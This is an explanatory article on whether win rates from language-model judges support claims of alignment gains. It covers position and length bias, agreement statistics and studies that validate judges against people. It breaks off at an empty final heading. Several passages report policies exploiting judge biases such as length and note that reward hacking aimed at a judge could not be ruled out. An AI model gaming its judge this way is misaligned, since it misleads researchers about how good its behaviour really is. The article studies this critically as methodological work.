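# Claiming alignment gains from unreliable model judges: how to check a win rate

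## Win rates from model judges and what they are taken to show

In language model research, a win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, now usually a language model itself, prefers one model's answer to another's. Researchers use win rates when they want to show that training has improved a model's behaviour. They give the same questions to the model being trained (the policy) and a comparison model (the baseline), then count how often the judge prefers the policy's answer. They take a high or rising win rate as evidence of an alignment gain, meaning that the policy's behaviour matches what people want more closely than before.

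Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) make a typical claim of this kind in *LSC-DPO*. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with several methods and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark with a model judge. The starting model scored 6.8%, the standard training method 19.2% and their new method 22.7%. Such scores can be produced without any person reading the answers. Other papers move quickly from them to claims about alignment. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that every method it tested beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 and on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, "confirming the effectiveness" of the training. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, label the win rate on their charts "preference alignment".

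### How training changes a policy

Most of these experiments start from a model that has learned to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on a fixed set of pairs and measures each change in probability against a frozen copy of the starting model.

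In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers during training, and a judge or a separate reward model scores each one. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that score well. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, adds a reward term based on checklists drawn from preference pairs.

The labels and scores can come from people, but they often come from another language model. GPT-4 scored the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, which Qu and colleagues used for training, as did Najafi and Fyshe. An experiment can therefore use a model judge both to score the training data and to evaluate the trained model.

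### From verdicts to a win rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways to use a model judge. In pairwise judging, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it is given one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes.

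In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can decide the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if both verdicts favored the same answer, and a tie otherwise.

With a tie counting as half a win, the formula for W wins, T ties and L losses is:

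$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{W + T + L}$$

In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the DPO-trained policy won 770 comparisons, tied 1 and lost 34. Counting the tie as half a win, its win rate was 770.5 / 805, or 95.7%. AlpacaEval 2 instead averages the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer across comparisons. With either method, a model scores 50% against itself.

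The meaning of a win rate depends on the baseline. Najafi and Fyshe compared each policy directly with its own starting model, so 50% meant no change. In AlpacaEval 2 the usual baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. Qu and colleagues report win rates of 6.8% and 22.7% against that much stronger model, and the gain is the difference between them. These figures do not measure how often the trained policy would beat its starting model in a direct comparison.

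### The benchmarks and length control

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled for *AlpacaFarm* from five public test sets to resemble real requests to a demonstration chatbot. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 user queries down to 500 difficult ones, many of them technical. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, usually yields an average score rather than a win rate. The costs below are estimates by Li, Chiang and colleagues.

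| Benchmark | Questions | Task of the judge | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Compare the policy with GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 difficult queries | Compare the policy with an early GPT-4, in both orders, on a five-point scale | $20 |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Score each answer from 1 to 10 | $10 |

Model judges tend to favour long answers, and AlpacaEval now corrects for this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how large the effect was by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against its own ordinary answers, 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

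$$P(\text{policy preferred}) = \text{logistic}\big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\big)$$

Here *m* is the policy and *b* is the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between their two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ captures how hard each instruction is. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the 95.7% win rate fell to 92.4%.

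*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression used for length control needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. If a policy always writes long answers, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. Length control also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for lists, unless the regression includes terms for them.

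### Why researchers use model judges

The most obvious reason to use a model judge is cost. In the AlpacaFarm study, 1,000 simulated judgments cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. At that rate, a human evaluation of one model on 805 instructions would cost around $240. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained 32 versions of a model to compare two methods across a grid of settings and evaluated every one. Human judgments for AlpacaEval alone would have cost them over $7,000, and each round would have taken days instead of hours. Another team can also repeat a model judge's evaluation by giving the same judge the same questions and prompt.

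Win rates from model judges would count for little if the judges disagreed with people, but a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly agreed with them. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The summary figure, over 80% agreement, became the usual justification for using model judges.

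The 80% figure leaves out every tie and every verdict that flipped when the answers changed places. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (63%), while chance agreement would be 33%. Both rates are much less reassuring than 80%. Agreement also varied with the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models, where chance would give 50%, to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

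### Reliability and validity

A model judge can give the same verdicts every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains this using two terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, or whether the same procedure gives the same result again. Validity concerns systematic error, or whether the scores reflect the concept they are supposed to measure. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be completely reliable but invalid as a measure of alignment. Swapping the order of answers or repeating a run tests reliability. Testing validity requires outside evidence, in this case human verdicts, though Chehbouni and colleagues add that these can also be poor evidence when the instructions to annotators are vague.

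An appendix by Qu and colleagues shows how much a win rate can depend on the choice of judge. Earlier Arena-Hard results used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can repeat them exactly. Qu and colleagues tested a set of publicly released models, all trained from the same starting model, on Arena-Hard with a newer judge, GPT-4.1. Every preference-optimised model scored below the starting model, which got 26.4%. The DPO model got 16.3%, and a model trained with SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, got 20.1%. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, models trained with such methods generally score above the starting model.

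The margins of error were about two points, so chance does not explain the reversal. The benchmarks use different prompts as well as different judges, and these policies may really be better at everyday requests and worse at hard technical ones. Either way, whether the policies counted as "better aligned" depended on which standard benchmark was used. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because they could not reproduce the original protocol.

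### Four assumptions between a win rate and an alignment gain

Inferring an alignment gain from a win rate requires four assumptions: the judge tracks what people want, its errors affect the policy and the baseline equally, the first two assumptions still hold after training changes the policy, and the difference exceeds the noise.

Benchmark designers mostly support the claim that judges track what people want with correlations between model rankings. Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Li and colleagues validated Arena-Hard similarly on 20 models. Those models came from many developers and differed widely in strength, whereas a policy and the model it was trained from are similar. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with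 Human Preference* found that automatic rankings get sharply worse when the models perform similarly. This is consistent with the MT-Bench study, where judges and people agreed 70% of the time on closely matched models.

These benchmarks also cover only part of "what people want". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety. In its documentation, tatsu-lab, which maintains AlpacaEval, warns that judges may favour style over factual accuracy and that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause. The group advises against replacing human evaluation with AlpacaEval for decisions such as whether to release a model.

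High agreement does not guarantee that errors fall equally. Let *p* be the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the policy. Let *a* be the rate at which the judge wrongly denies the policy a win, and *b* the rate at which it wrongly grants one. Leaving ties aside, the judge's win rate, as a fraction, is

$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the policy is no better than the baseline, so people prefer its response in half of comparisons (*p* = 0.5). If the judge's error rate is 20% whichever response people prefer, the errors cancel and the win rate is 50%. If the judge errs in 10% of the comparisons where people prefer the policy (*a*) and 30% of those where they prefer the baseline (*b*), it still agrees with people 80% of the time, but the win rate is 60%. Equal error rates below 50% pull a win rate towards 50% and so understate a real gain, but unequal error rates, known as differential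 error, can show a gain where there is none. Any feature that the judge overvalues and that training makes more common, such as length, will have this effect.

Training can also make a judge unreliable even if it was adequate at the start. AlpacaEval's designers, for example, did not control for length at first because people showed a similar bias towards longer answers in the data they had analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones trained on preference feedback. The earlier comparison with people no longer applied because the same judge was now scoring different answers.

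Noise is the only one of the four that an author can check without human labels. For a win rate *p* over *n* questions, the standard error is at most √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which for 805 questions is 1.5 points at a win rate of 25% and 1.8 points at 50%. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 25.15% for its own method and 24.60% for DPO, a lead of about a third of one standard error. Chen and colleagues are more careful with their Arena-Hard scores of 42.9% for DPO and 41.5% for their own method. The intervals overlap, and they report no significant difference. Because rival policies answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can detect smaller gaps than separate intervals suggest, though neither accounts for variation between training runs. Gains over the starting model are usually far larger. In the AdaDPO experiments, DPO raised the length-controlled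 win rate from 28.5% to 46.4%, a gap that sampling noise cannot explain but judge error could.

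## How published papers check their judges

If judge error could explain a gain, readers need to know whether anyone compared the judge's judgments with human ones. Two 2026 reviews, one of text generation as a whole and one of healthcare, found that these comparisons are often missing or small.

### How often authors compare judges with people

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) conducted the larger review, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (natural language generation). They collected 14,171 papers from 2020 to 2025 from four language research conferences, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG. Three open language models read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether it dealt with text generation, and whether it evaluated the text with automatic metrics such as word overlap, with a model judge, and with people. The team combined the answers by majority vote, and a fourth model checked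 them against the full text. They kept only papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended text output, which left 3,334.

Eleven researchers labelled 110 of the papers by hand to check the models' answers. The models' final answer on whether a paper used a model judge matched the human label 95% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 89% of the time. The models missed no paper that used a judge, but 16% of the papers they flagged did not use one. The later filtering by task probably removed some of these mistakes, though the counts may still be a little high.

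It was harder to tell whether a paper had compared its judge with people. Nine researchers labelled 90 papers for this question, and two readers of the same paper agreed only 76% of the time, so it seems that even specialists often cannot tell. The model's answers matched the merged human labels in 89% of cases.

Model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Over the whole period, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. But after adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, so model judges have not simply replaced people.

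A paper can include human evaluation without using it to check the judge. The review gives several figures for how often authors compared the judge with human evaluation, and they differ because each has a different denominator.

| Papers counted | Number of papers | Share that compared judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |
| Used a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
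| All papers, 2020–2025 | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| All papers, 2025 only | – | 16% |

The first three rows describe the same 254 papers. The second row is the most useful, because a paper without a judge has nothing to validate. The 7.6% is low partly because it covers several years when almost nobody used model judges. In 2025, 16% of all papers made the comparison and 46% used a judge, so roughly 35% of the papers with a judge validated it, which is close to the rate for the whole period.

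Of the other 425 papers with a judge, 246 reported no human evaluation. The remaining 179 used both people and a judge but did not explicitly compare the two. In about three-quarters of those 179, people and the judge assessed at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison was probably possible.

### What the comparisons found

Yang and colleagues used human readers to find out how well judges and people agreed, because a model reader had found only about four results per paper where people found fourteen. The model missed results mainly because converting the PDFs to plain text lost most of the tables. In the 70 papers that people read for this purpose, the typical correlation between judge and human scores was moderately high for overall quality, but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with wide variation between results. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on the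 pattern of scores, and 0 means no relationship.) Judges also agreed poorly with people about how useful a text was for its task.

A win rate usually records an overall preference, so the result for overall quality is the most relevant. But that result gives little support to a claim about a specific quality, such as harmlessness, that nobody checked separately. The low correlation for fluency may partly be a statistical effect. Current models rarely write clumsy sentences, and when nearly every text deserves a high score, small disagreements lower the correlation. All the correlations could also be too high, because they come only from papers that reported a comparison, and researchers who found poor agreement may have changed the judge or left the result out.

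These figures describe research on text generation, and the rate for alignment papers could differ. Dialogue, translation, summarisation and question answering account for 78% of the sample. Yang and colleagues left out instruction following, the task closest to AlpacaEval, because they thought it tested compliance with constraints rather than text quality. Of the 131 instruction-following papers they excluded, 28% reported a win rate. The sample also covers only four conferences, which don't include the main machine learning venues, such as NeurIPS, where the original DPO and SimPO papers appeared. The part of the sample closest to alignment research is the work on dialogue, where 47 papers used a judge to score safety.

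### Validation in healthcare

Human validation of model judges is often limited even in medicine, where errors can harm patients and qualified experts exist. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) screened 11,727 records for *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found 49 studies that used model judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the rest was three. Some of those experts wrote reference answers instead of rating the same outputs as the judge, so a study can involve experts without measuring their agreement with the judge.

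A few studies were much more thorough. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, involved 262 physicians, and the MedHELM benchmark involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties.

Tests for known biases were rarer than human involvement. Li and colleagues found no such tests in 36 of the 49 studies. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two tested whether judges favoured their own output, and one tested for a preference for long answers. Twenty-seven studies used only GPT models as judges. A GPT judge scoring another GPT model's text may miss errors that both models tend to make.

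The judges' agreement with experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The lower figures do not necessarily mean the judges were poor, because a judge cannot be expected to match experts much more closely than they match each other. On HealthBench, agreement between models and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

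Like the text-generation review, this review provides little direct information about win rates, because only seven of the 49 studies compared answers in pairs and only three used a judge's scores to train a model.

### Relying on a benchmark or an earlier study

Both reviews count checks, but how good a check is matters as much as whether a paper has one. Recent papers on training and alignment offer very different kinds of evidence for their judges. The simplest is the name of a well-known benchmark. Najafi and Fyshe list "strong and consistent preference alignment" among their contributions and cite win rates on AlpacaEval 2 as evidence. They trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters with DPO, SimPO and their own method, and plotted each model's length-controlled win rate against its average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding and reasoning, over five passes through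 the training data.

The accuracy scores use answer keys, but the win rates depend on a model judge. AlpacaEval's designers validated that judge by ranking very different chat models, not successive versions of a single 135-million-parameter model.

Other researchers cite an earlier study in which judges agreed with people. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this for the training judge in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used reinforcement learning to study when models learn to exploit vulnerable users, for example by encouraging someone to take up smoking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulated the users by predicting how satisfied each would be with an answer, and its predictions served as the reward. To support this set-up, they cited Dou and colleagues (2025) as showing that simulated feedback can closely approximate human judgments.

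Eshuijs and colleagues also compared their training judge with a second language model and found low agreement. They report this as a limitation and suggest that the task is subjective. Dou and colleagues' work on simulated users in general did not settle whether this judge could predict how these users would react.

An earlier study is better evidence when it tested the same judge on the same quality and on similar answers. Yang and colleagues' proposed checklist accepts public benchmark results if the benchmark covers the quality in question. The 80% agreement figure from MT-Bench would rarely meet that standard today, because it comes from a 2023 test of GPT-4 judging answers from six models of the time.

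### Checking one model against another

A second model judge is much cheaper than a panel of people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used one to check their scores. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to react to a betrayal, and collected three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They took it as evidence of misalignment if a model's average score was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

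For the check, GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the completions using the same prompt. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.627, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667. The two judges' scores differed by 2.27 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Claude. When Claude scored the same completions three times at the most predictable setting, it gave identical scores 94% of the time, which shows that its scores are highly reliable but not that they are valid.

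Schreiber and Goldstein argue that their conclusions depend on relative scores, which would not change if one judge were harsher than the other. This is fair if both judges rank the completions similarly, but the rank correlation was only 0.60.

Their check also could not test the main finding. They chose the 100 completions to include similar numbers of low, medium and high scores, and mixed models that had become misaligned with models that had not. In this sample, both judges rated completions from models trained on insecure code as *more* aligned on average, by 1.04 points for Claude and 0.54 for GPT-4.1-mini. This reversal does not contradict the main finding, because the sample was not designed to measure it. A direct test would have the second judge rescore all of each model's completions, which Schreiber and Goldstein leave to future work.

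A different judge is more likely to change the conclusion about a small effect than a large one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the study, the reported drop in alignment was 3.1 points in one training run and 4.4 in another. For Qwen3-235B, the only other open model with a consistent effect, it was 1.0 and 1.2 points. Both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, so human ratings would still be needed to show that either one measures misalignment correctly.

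### Admitting that the judge is unchecked

Some researchers report that they have not tested their judge. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. Each question had a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the rubric and the source passage, while the Llama model received only the question. On questions held back from training, the Llama model's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7% of the available marks. Supervised fine-tuning on the same documents reached 41.8%.

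The same judge supplied the training reward, guided the choice of which version of the policy to report, and produced the final scores. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the judge's agreement with people or other judges, and that their results do not rule out reward hacking aimed at this judge. They describe four safeguards: a low-randomness setting, a fixed output format, access to the source passage, and evaluation on unseen questions. These may make the scores steadier and better informed, but none measures whether the scores are right. Unseen questions can reveal that a policy has memorised its training examples, but a policy that has learned a style the judge overrates would score well on those questions too.

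The most useful evidence in the paper comes from four tests with answer keys, which need no judge. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a harder set. On the two versions of GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it rose from about 25%, which is no better than guessing, to about 33%. These results suggest that the policy improved at something beyond getting higher scores from the judge. They do not show how much of the 46-point gain in rubric score was real, and they come from a single training run without confidence intervals.

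In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar problem, which they call "circular-evaluation risk". They trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. To build preference pairs, they combined a language model's rating of each explanation with a score from a small classifier, which estimated how likely the explanation was to imply the correct answer. They then measured improvement with the same classifier, whose score rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject.

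Bao and colleagues cite pairwise verdicts from an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, as one protection against circularity. They had it make 100 comparisons in each of three contests, and interpreted the three results very differently.

| Contest | Result | How Bao and colleagues explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Final Qwen3-8B policy against its starting model | Policy won 95–5 | The training worked |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-2 against an earlier DPO version | Fine-tuned model won 69–31 | The judge prefers long answers |
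| Final Qwen3-8B policy against GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini won 95–5 | The judge prefers long answers |

The judge may well prefer long answers, as many do. But if that bias is strong enough to explain a 95–5 defeat, the 95–5 victory is weak evidence unless something rules out the same bias there. Self-preference could also have contributed to the third result, since GPT-4o-mini was judging its own answers, and those answers may also have been the better ones.

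The classifier results are also inconclusive. The classifier score for Qwen3-8B, the model with the 95% win rate, fell in three of the five subjects. Human verdicts on a sample from each contest would have helped show which explanation was right. Bao and colleagues instead suggest a larger, separate classifier as a further check, which would address the circularity but would not show what people prefer.

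### A blind human check

Eshuijs and colleagues' training judge agreed poorly with a second model, but they took much more care over their evaluation judge. They used a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so that a policy could not score well merely by producing responses that the training judge rated highly. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 1 to 10 for harm, such as encouraging a user's drug use or echoing a user's political views.

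The three researchers then rated 150 responses, 50 from each of their simulated settings. They used the definitions they had given the judge and did not know which model had written a response, how far its training had progressed or what score the judge had given. To set a human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the average of the other two raters' scores, then compared the judge's scores with the same averages.

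| Measure of agreement with the other two raters | Third human rater | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Rank correlation | 0.822 | 0.831 |

The judge used by Eshuijs and colleagues matched the other raters about as well as a third person did, but it rated harmful advice more leniently than the researchers did in both settings that involved personal advice. They therefore use its scores to track changes during training and warn against using them to measure how safe the responses are. A benchmark win rate or a check against another model could not have justified this distinction, because neither shows how far the judge's scale differs from a human one.

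The check still has limits. The raters designed the study, so they may have understood "harm" in a way that outsiders would not. They also picked responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. The 150 responses were spread over 11 models, and about 14 per model is too few to show whether the judge was more lenient towards some models than others.

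The main results depend on how much more harmful a model's responses are to vulnerable users than to other users. Nearly all of the 150 responses were to vulnerable users, so they provide good evidence about the judge's accuracy for that group but very little for other users.

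## Measuring a judge's agreement with people

Eshuijs and colleagues' blind check includes most steps of a procedure that authors can apply to any win rate. In this procedure, authors name the quality they claim to have improved, sample answers from the policies being compared, and collect several blind human verdicts on each item. They then compare how well the judge agrees with those verdicts with how well people agree with each other.

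### Collecting human verdicts

The same judge can recognise one quality well and another badly, so it is important to name the quality being judged. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using seven criteria that included whether a reply validated a delusion. The judges' agreement with the human consensus, corrected for chance, averaged 0.66 out of a possible 1, but results for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Authors who claim greater safety should therefore check agreement on each criterion separately.

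The sample should come from the trained policy and its baseline, because a judge's agreement with people depends on the text being judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people on medical concepts in their original form (0.78) but poorly on altered versions (0.24). Training can also change text in ways that lower agreement, as AlpacaEval's problem with length showed.

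About 100 items with three annotators each are enough for the statistical tests described below, but they give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the judge agrees with people on 78 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way.

Raters should not know which policy wrote an answer or what the judge decided. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with language models, the annotators' majority label matched the judge's on 79% of items. Agreement rose to 97% after the researchers showed annotators the judge's label and explanation for the disputed items and asked whether the label was acceptable. Some annotators may have noticed their own mistakes, but those corrections can't be separated from deference to a plausible explanation, and the researchers warn against treating the 97% as independent agreement.

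In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) plan to check the judges of a dental hygiene tutor by having experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. They have not yet done this, so they have compared their judges only with other judges.

### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

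$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each verdict at the same overall rate but without regard to the item.

Suppose a person and a judge compare a policy with its baseline on 100 questions. Each prefers the policy 85 times, and they agree on 78 questions.

| | Judge prefers policy | Judge prefers baseline | Total |
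|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers policy | 74 | 11 | 85 |
| Person prefers baseline | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.14. A judge that chose the policy every time would reach 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.

The judge's win rate is correct here because the 11 errors in each direction cancel. But the judge is wrong in 13% of the cases where the person prefers the policy (11 of 85) and 73% of the cases where the person prefers the baseline (11 of 15). At those error rates, a policy that people preferred half the time would have a judged win rate of 80%.

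Raw agreement of about 80% can also occur with a much higher kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa, by contrast, can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of items, but kappa was only 0.067 because they labelled almost everything as correct. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) attributes this "kappa paradox" to expected agreement being so close to observed agreement that a few verdicts can change kappa greatly, even pushing it below zero. When one label dominates, a low kappa can mean that the judge misses the rarer label, or that the sample had too few cases to tell.

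For this reason *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement beside the corrected figures. When the right answers are known, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on each label. If we treat the person's verdicts as correct, that average is 57% in the example, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Publishing the full table of counts is better, because readers can then compute any of these figures. They can also see how little evidence there is about the rare verdict, since 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 55%.

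Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to more than two raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing labels, so different people can rate different items, and on a numerical scale it can weight small disagreements less than large ones.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, suits judges that give scores. It measures whether the judge and people put the answers in the same order, but ignores whether their scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using ordinary correlation, which also ignores consistent differences in scores. A judge that marks answers about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. A high correlation across the whole sample may also hide that the judge is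 harsh on only one of the two policies.

### Comparing the judge with a human standard

Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is fair only if both figures measure the same thing. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion, so a judge's agreement with the majority will usually be higher than one person's agreement with another.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. It leaves out one annotator at a time and measures, item by item, how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. One figure is the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and another is the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that annotator if

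$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators. They call this share the "winning rate", which has nothing to do with a policy's win rate.

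None of the six models, including GPT-4o, passed the test on MT-Bench, the source of the familiar 80% agreement figure. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items but did not significantly beat any of the three experts. The data covered only 120 items, with about two experts per item, so leaving one expert out usually left only one to compare against. Failure under these conditions means that the evidence did not justify replacing people with the judge, but it does not show that the judge was worse than they were.

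The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%.

They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed very closely with each other on it (0.90). One image dataset had known correct labels, so they could check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups at least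 as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing such a comparison means little if people barely agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Using Calderon and colleagues' method, they found that 84.1% of the time, their judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the other participants at least as well as the person left out did. They concluded that the judge was well aligned with human judgment. But pairs of participants agreed only 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

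The 84.1% counts every tie in the judge's favour, and the judge ties whenever it gives the same verdict as the person left out. A judge that decided by coin toss would score about 66%, by a rough calculation from the 56% figure. The judge also agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, modestly better than a typical participant, who would have done so on up to about 67%. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and in their simulations random labels sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1.

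Han and colleagues compare kappas directly. Their 54 judges and three human annotators marked 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0, half or full credit. Judges first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 achieved it. Each one's average kappa with the three people then became a human-likeness score:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

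The last two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. Han and colleagues classed 23 judges with *z* between −1 and 1 as human-like and four with *z* above 1 as "super-consistent". They say super-consistent judges could be more reliable or could be oversimplifying their judgments.

The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people and is very small, so tiny differences in kappa decide a judge's class. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 had a *z* of almost 0, and one with 0.813 had a *z* of 1.45. The result also applies to a much easier task than choosing the better of two open-ended answers. People reached an average kappa of 0.80 when they had a reference answer to mark against, while the equivalent figure on MT-Bench, where they compared conversations, was 0.49.

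### Describing agreement accurately

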